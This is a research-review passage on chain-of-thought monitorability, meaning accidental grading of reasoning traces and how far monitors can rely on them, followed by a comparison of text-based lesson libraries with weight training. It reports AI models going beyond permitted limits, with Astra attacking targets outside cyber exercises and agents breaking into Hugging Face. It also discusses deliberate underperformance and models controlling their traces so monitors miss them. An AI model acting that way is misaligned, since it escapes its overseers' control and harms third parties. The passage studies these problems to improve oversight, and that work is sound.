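Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the reasoning traces in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's traces near the end of training. Graders had also seen traces from Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to prevent this. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes the company for letting this happen more than once.

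Redwood, an AI safety research group, argues that a simple inspection would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are affected, 100 randomly chosen episodes have a 99.98% chance of including at least one. For the smaller error, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, the chance is below 1%. Redwood also suggests an automatic check that changes only the trace and tests whether the reward changes.

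The disclosure shows that the reward function received the traces, but not how often a trace's content changed the reward or whether Mythos Preview's traces became less informative as a result. Redwood says the error significantly reduces its confidence in the traces.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models put less of their reasoning into traces than OpenAI's models do, but he doesn't think the accidents are the main cause. He thinks Claude models don't sharply separate the trace from the answer, so training that rewards good-looking answers also shapes the trace. If he is right, hiding traces from graders gives only partial protection. He also expects training on traces to affect what a model writes down more than what it can do without writing.

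A better test might compare how well Mythos Preview controls its traces on tasks affected by the error and on similar unaffected tasks. A commenter on Redwood's post quotes a passage that limits the error to computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks. Better control on those tasks would be evidence that the error had an effect.

OpenAI accidentally graded chains of thought during some RL runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models, but not for GPT-5.5. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (OpenAI, 2026) found no clear reduction in monitorability, though the company could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI also built an automatic scan for such errors and ran it on past training runs. The person who reviewed the investigation for Redwood Research said the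 evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have added.

### Figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. All three had reported new difficulties with their most capable models.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards include a score for unfaithful thinking from an automated audit of model behaviour. Davies and Bearman describe such thinking as consistently present but less common in more powerful models. Anthropic also reports how well monitors detect sabotage with and without access to the reasoning trace. It found that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its trace slightly better than Mythos Preview with the most effective prompt. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that Mythos Preview had more control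 with the default prompt.

Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, although its reasoning traces were still legible and informative. Argon had no more control over its traces than Gemini 3.1 Pro had over traces of the same length.

These results can't be used to rank the companies, because each company defines and tests the properties differently. Davies and Bearman say that each of their five recommended indicators has been reported by at least one developer. That count includes partial reports, and the only indicator that any of the three developers reports in full is how much monitoring improves with access to the trace.

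### How much a monitor can rely on traces

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called traces a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Their co-authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several outside groups. Google DeepMind's safety team has since defended traces against the view that they are often unfaithful. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, credit the team with changing opinion in the field.

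Reasoning traces can reveal information missing from a model's actions. AISI gave Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. Its actions alone could not show whether it had misunderstood the limits. In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to produce such attacks, Astra considered the limits in every trace but still often went beyond them. In the traces, it also considered that the environment might be simulated, but AISI could not tell how much this influenced its actions.

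OpenAI makes a similar argument based on a real incident. In July 2026, agents running its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says its trace monitoring would probably have caught them if it had been running. This is the developer's own untested judgement, and the models' traces were not yet as sparse as Astra's.

*Astra is hard to monitor* argues against relying on traces, because a task can require written reasoning without requiring incriminating reasoning. This is a reply to OpenAI's argument that a model which needs a trace for a task will reveal what it is doing. A bookkeeper who is falsifying accounts, for example, may need to write down that 7 × 26 is 182, which looks innocent. In the test with secret mathematics problems, however, the monitor was looking for exactly the reasoning that Astra needed.

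The commentary also objects to OpenAI using traces to support its claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning that Astra behaves more as its developers intend. If Astra's traces leave more out, a lack of suspicious reasoning in them is weaker evidence of alignment than it was for Sol. The objection doesn't affect results based only on what Astra did.

Suppose a model deliberately underperforms in 1% of runs and the monitor raises no false alarms. If the monitor catches 90% of those runs, the model deliberately underperformed in about 0.1% of the runs it clears. If it catches only 11%, the upper limit for Astra in the test with deliberate wrong answers, that share is about 0.9%, so reading the trace has hardly reduced the original 1% risk. An explicit statement of intent to cheat would still be a good reason to investigate.

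### What outsiders can check

Most of these figures come from the companies that sell the models. Outsiders often cannot repeat the tests because they don't have the raw traces. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives users only summaries of its models' reasoning, and Google's API returns only an encrypted signature. AISI found that the summaries were missing in up to 80% of cases on long simulated cyber tasks, which could undermine outside monitoring that depends on them.

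Evaluators with special access also face limits. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's traces for two days. It had no access to Sol's, so it compared how often Astra mentioned being tested with how often the older GPT-5.5 did. Companies have reasons to withhold traces, since competitors could train on them and a trace may contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving raw traces and relevant details of the architecture only to qualified evaluators, who could then check the published figures.

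Even with better access, a monitorability score would not measure faithfulness, as the title of *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) indicates. A high score for detecting programs that cheat their tests is also weak evidence of whether the same model would mention a patient's opinion that had changed its answer.

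## Reasoning knowledge kept as text instead of weights

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged, store what the model learns as text, and put some of that text in the prompt when a new problem arrives. Comparing this approach with training helps show which difficulties come from storing knowledge in weights and which also occur when it is stored as text.

### A library of lessons

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, built such a system for agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser. The library starts empty, and every task goes through the same loop:

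1. The system converts the task into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar content. It uses this to find lessons from the most similar past tasks.
2. It adds those lessons to the model's instructions, and the model attempts the task.
3. A language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing a correct answer.
4. The model writes new lessons. A success yields a strategy, and a failure yields a warning.
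5. The system adds the new lessons to the library.

Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and the advice. For example, after a failed attempt at 7 × 26, the advice might be to compare any product with a rounded estimate, such as 7 × 25 = 175.

The model now draws its trace and answer from

p(z, y | x, M(x); θ),

where M(x) stands for the lessons retrieved for problem x, and θ for the weights. Training changes θ, while the library changes only M.

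On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the library raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8% and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. Storing records of whole attempts instead of lessons gave Gemini a success rate of 42.1%. The other systems also stored text, so the comparison doesn't test lessons against training.

### What text makes easier

A person can read, correct, date or delete an entry in the library. Deletion is also local in a way that weight editing is not. If the system would not have retrieved an entry for some problem, deleting it changes neither the prompt nor the weights used for that problem, so the model's behaviour there can't change. Deleting every entry restores the original model.

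These advantages depend partly on what the entries record. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* recommends storing each piece of knowledge with its source, the conditions under which it holds and the evidence for it, but notes that developers often leave out the source and conditions. ReasoningBank's format has no separate field for any of the three. If the judge mistakes a failure for a success, a bad strategy enters the library, and a later reader may have trouble tracing its source.

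### Lessons compared with RL in mathematics

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai et al., 2025) adapts the algorithm behind R1 to text. The model makes five attempts at each problem. If some succeed and others fail, it compares them and writes down what made the difference, instead of calculating a score for each attempt as ordinary RL would. It then adds, deletes or rewrites entries in a library of these lessons, which the system includes in later prompts.

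They used 100 problems and went through them three times. The RL results in the table come from other teams, who typically used thousands of problems. All the models could run code.

| Model | Method | Learning cost | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL (ReTool) | about $10,000 | 29.6% → 67.0% | 23.1% → 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL (AFM) | about $10,000 | 29.6% → 66.7% | 23.1% → 59.8% |
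| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | Lessons | about $4 | 29.1% → 33.5% | 19.5% → 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Lessons | about $3 | 13.5% → 14.9% | 9.6% → 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Lessons | about $18 | 80.0% → 82.7% | 67.9% → 73.3% |

The two models with 32 billion weights started from nearly the same score on AIME 2024. RL added 37 points to one, and lessons added 4 to the other. The models and the amounts of data differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a short list of lessons captures only a small part of what a model learns from RL. This comparison is fairer than the one the researchers emphasise, in which DeepSeek with $18 worth of lessons beats the models that cost $10,000 to train. DeepSeek has 671 billion weights and already beat those models without any lessons.

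This is somewhat surprising if, as Venhoff and colleagues argue, RL mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, because advice about timing can be written down. But their hybrid made its choices token by token, and a general rule such as "check your result" doesn't specify when checking would help.

The experience behind the lessons seemed to matter. When DeepSeek wrote the same number of lessons without solving any problems first, it scored 79.8% and 67.3%, slightly lower than with no lessons. On a web-search test, lessons lowered the score of a smaller model, QwQ-32B, from 27.5% to 25.5%. The researchers take this as a sign that the method needs a capable model, but the drop amounts to one question out of 51.

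Learning lessons costs less than training a model, but using them can cost more. The researchers estimate that each AIME problem costs about $0.02 with DeepSeek and its lessons, and $0.005 with the ReTool model on fully used hardware. This difference would cancel the saving on training after about 665,000 problems. However, much of it probably comes from DeepSeek's size, and a service with few users would also pay for idle hardware if it ran the ReTool model.

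The clearest advantage of lessons is stability. Continued training often makes a model forget existing skills. For example, ReTool's training in mathematics lowered its base model's web-search score from 31.9% to 18.3%. A developer who uses lessons can swap the mathematics library for a web-search library without changing the model.

### Text and weights tuned on the same model

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, made a fairer comparison by tuning text and weights on the same model, Qwen3 8B. Their method has no library to search. It rewrites the model's instructions instead:

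1. A language model reads a few attempts, their scores and any written feedback, such as the error messages from a failed program.
2. It proposes a revised instruction.
3. The system tests the revision on the same few problems and keeps it only if the score improves.

The system also keeps any version that does best on at least one validation problem, so that it doesn't end up refining only one idea. RL used 24,000 attempts per task to train a LoRA, while the text method used between 1,839 and 7,051.

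| Task | Original | RL | Rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

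The average score rose from 45 to 55 with rewritten instructions and to 49 with RL. Most of the rewritten instructions' lead over RL comes from the two document tasks, where a useful strategy is easy to state. One rewritten instruction, for example, is to search for what the first document left out instead of rephrasing the question. Results in mathematics were mixed. RL scored 6 points higher on AIME, but that is only about 2 of the 30 problems.

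The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of storing knowledge as text, because the text method could also use written feedback, whereas RL received only a numerical score. Agrawal and colleagues also note that recent RL studies have used up to hundreds of thousands of attempts, so RL might have caught up with more attempts. Training all the weights instead of a LoRA gave a similar result.

Text developed with one model can also be used by another. Instructions developed with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0 to 62.0, compared with 65.2 for instructions developed with GPT-4.1 Mini itself. A LoRA can't be transferred this way because its matrices fit only the model it modifies. Some written lessons may still work only for the model that wrote them. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* therefore recommends separating facts about the environment, such as how a website is organised, from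 advice about how a particular model should work.

### Worked examples, reflections and SFT

*Can Past Experience Accelerate LLM Reasoning?* (Pan and Zhao, 2025) compares text with SFT by measuring how much computation a model saved on later questions. The experiments used two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and ten mathematics questions, each with 20 variants at every level of similarity. Putting earlier worked solutions in the prompt saved 27.4% of the computation on average. SFT on those solutions saved 10.8%, and three kinds of written reflection saved between 3.6% and 8.8%.

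The SFT baseline was weak because it took only one LoRA training step after each correct answer. At two of the four similarity levels, the later questions had the same answer as the earlier ones, so a model with the worked solution in its prompt could copy the answer. Copying can't explain all of the savings, because the largest, 56%, came from questions with new numbers. But for most of the methods, Pan and Zhao counted only the answers or search steps the model generated, which leaves out the compute used to read a longer prompt.

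The savings from worked solutions stopped growing after three questions, while those from SFT kept growing. Pan and Zhao attribute this plateau to the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, being full. But their settings allowed at most three examples, so a higher limit might have delayed the plateau.

### The costs of a growing library

Every lesson in the prompt takes up space and adds computation, so a large library needs retrieval. As with weight editing, this is difficult because a procedure has no obvious cue. A lesson learned from 7 × 26 should also apply to seven boxes of 26 eggs, but a search based on similar content might return lessons about eggs. In Pan and Zhao's experiments, some kinds of memory increased computation and lowered accuracy when the stored questions had little in common with the new one.

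Entries can also conflict. One lesson might recommend splitting 26 into 20 and 6, and another rounding it to 30. ReasoningBank appends new lessons, so both would stay in the library, and the model would have to choose whenever it received both. Training-Free GRPO can merge or delete them, but rewriting can lose details. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, that a summary can lose the exact name or date that a later action needs and still score well on general tests of recall. They also warn that an old entry can override newer evidence if nothing marks it as out of date.

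The reflections in Pan and Zhao's study show why it is hard to choose the right level of detail. Some repeated figures from one problem, such as $1,000 at 5% interest for three years, which could mislead the model on the next. Reflections that the model kept revising were more general and saved more computation, but much of their advice was vague, such as to use consistent units and check each calculation.

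### Lessons that a model ignores

A model may do better with a library even if it makes little use of the lessons' content. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in four systems, including ReasoningBank, in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. They corrupted the lessons or replaced them with irrelevant text or strings of symbols, and measured how often the agent still succeeded. Where a system also stored records of whole attempts, they emptied those records, shuffled their steps or swapped in records from unrelated tasks.

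Damaging the records usually lowered performance considerably, but damaging the lessons usually made little difference. ReasoningBank is the clearest case because it stores only lessons. Removing them made Gemini 2.5 Flash less successful on all four groups of web tasks tested, but corrupted lessons, irrelevant text and meaningless symbols worked about as well as the real lessons. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the presence or format of the extra text, much as filler tokens can improve an answer without containing any reasoning.

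The pattern also appeared in larger and newer models. Zhao and colleagues point to three causes: many lessons are too vague, models rely more on the immediate context than on retrieved advice, and some tasks need no advice because the model's existing knowledge is sufficient. On two sets of difficult exam questions, lessons and records had similar effects.

Success rates are an imperfect measure of whether a model uses a lesson. A model might act differently and still succeed equally often, or sensibly ignore a nonsensical lesson. But if the content of the real lessons had mattered much to success, replacing it with symbols should have lowered success rates more than it did. The finding also doesn't apply equally to every text method. GEPA keeps an instruction only if it improves the score, and a 20-point gain on HotpotQA is hard to attribute to extra text alone.

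Even when a model does use a lesson, reading the lesson doesn't reveal how the model uses it, because the model interprets the text using the same weights that are hard to inspect. Agrawal and colleagues demonstrated this by searching for harmless-looking instructions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail. One prompt they found added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary request for an answer in a set format. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of filling it in. Few people would have predicted this effect from reading the prompt. Text does make such effects easier to test, since a researcher can change one sentence and run the model again.

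### Deletion and attribution

*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* argues that nobody can directly read or cite knowledge in weights, or move it to another model, and that the record of where the knowledge came from is lost. This is a position paper in favour of explicit records, but its claims about weights fit the difficulties researchers have had with editing and unlearning. A library can store the source of each lesson when it is written, whereas with weights a researcher has to estimate afterwards which training documents influenced an answer.

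Deleting text is simpler than unlearning, but it can also be incomplete. Ding and colleagues point out that a deleted record may survive in other material derived from it. If a model has merged a faulty rounding lesson into a general guide to multiplication, deleting the original leaves the guide unchanged. The developer can find the guide if each entry lists the entries it came from. Ding and colleagues found that research has focused more on accumulating and retrieving such information than on controlling or removing it. Deleting a lesson also doesn't change the weights, so a model may keep using a method after every written mention of it is gone.

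### Separate adapters as memory

A developer can also store new knowledge in weights that are kept separate from the original model. In *Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) freeze the base model and train a new group of LoRAs for each domain, such as mathematics, science or code. They freeze each group before training the next. While the model works on a problem, the LoRAs produce vectors that the system inserts into the model's internal state.

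The system chooses a group without being told the domain. For each one, a small network learns to compress and reconstruct the base model's activations at the end of a prompt. It does this well for prompts like those it trained on and badly for others, so the system selects the group

s* = argmin ℓₛ(h),

where h is the activation and ℓₛ is the reconstruction error for group s. If the error is too high for every group, the system uses the base model alone. After training on all the domains in sequence, average accuracy was 10.4% above the base model's. None of the competing methods beat the base model consistently when the order of the domains changed.

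This design prevents later training from overwriting earlier adapters, but it doesn't guarantee stable behaviour. Each new domain adds another group to choose from, so a mathematics problem that used to go to the mathematics group might now go to the code group. The researchers also set the threshold to accept 95% of each domain's validation examples, so it excludes about 5% of familiar prompts.

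A developer could remove a whole domain by deleting its group, which would be much cleaner than unlearning it from shared weights. Removing one faulty method within mathematics would still require editing or retraining that group. The stored memories are vectors, so a person can't read them like a lesson. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* doesn't count adapters as explicit knowledge for this reason.
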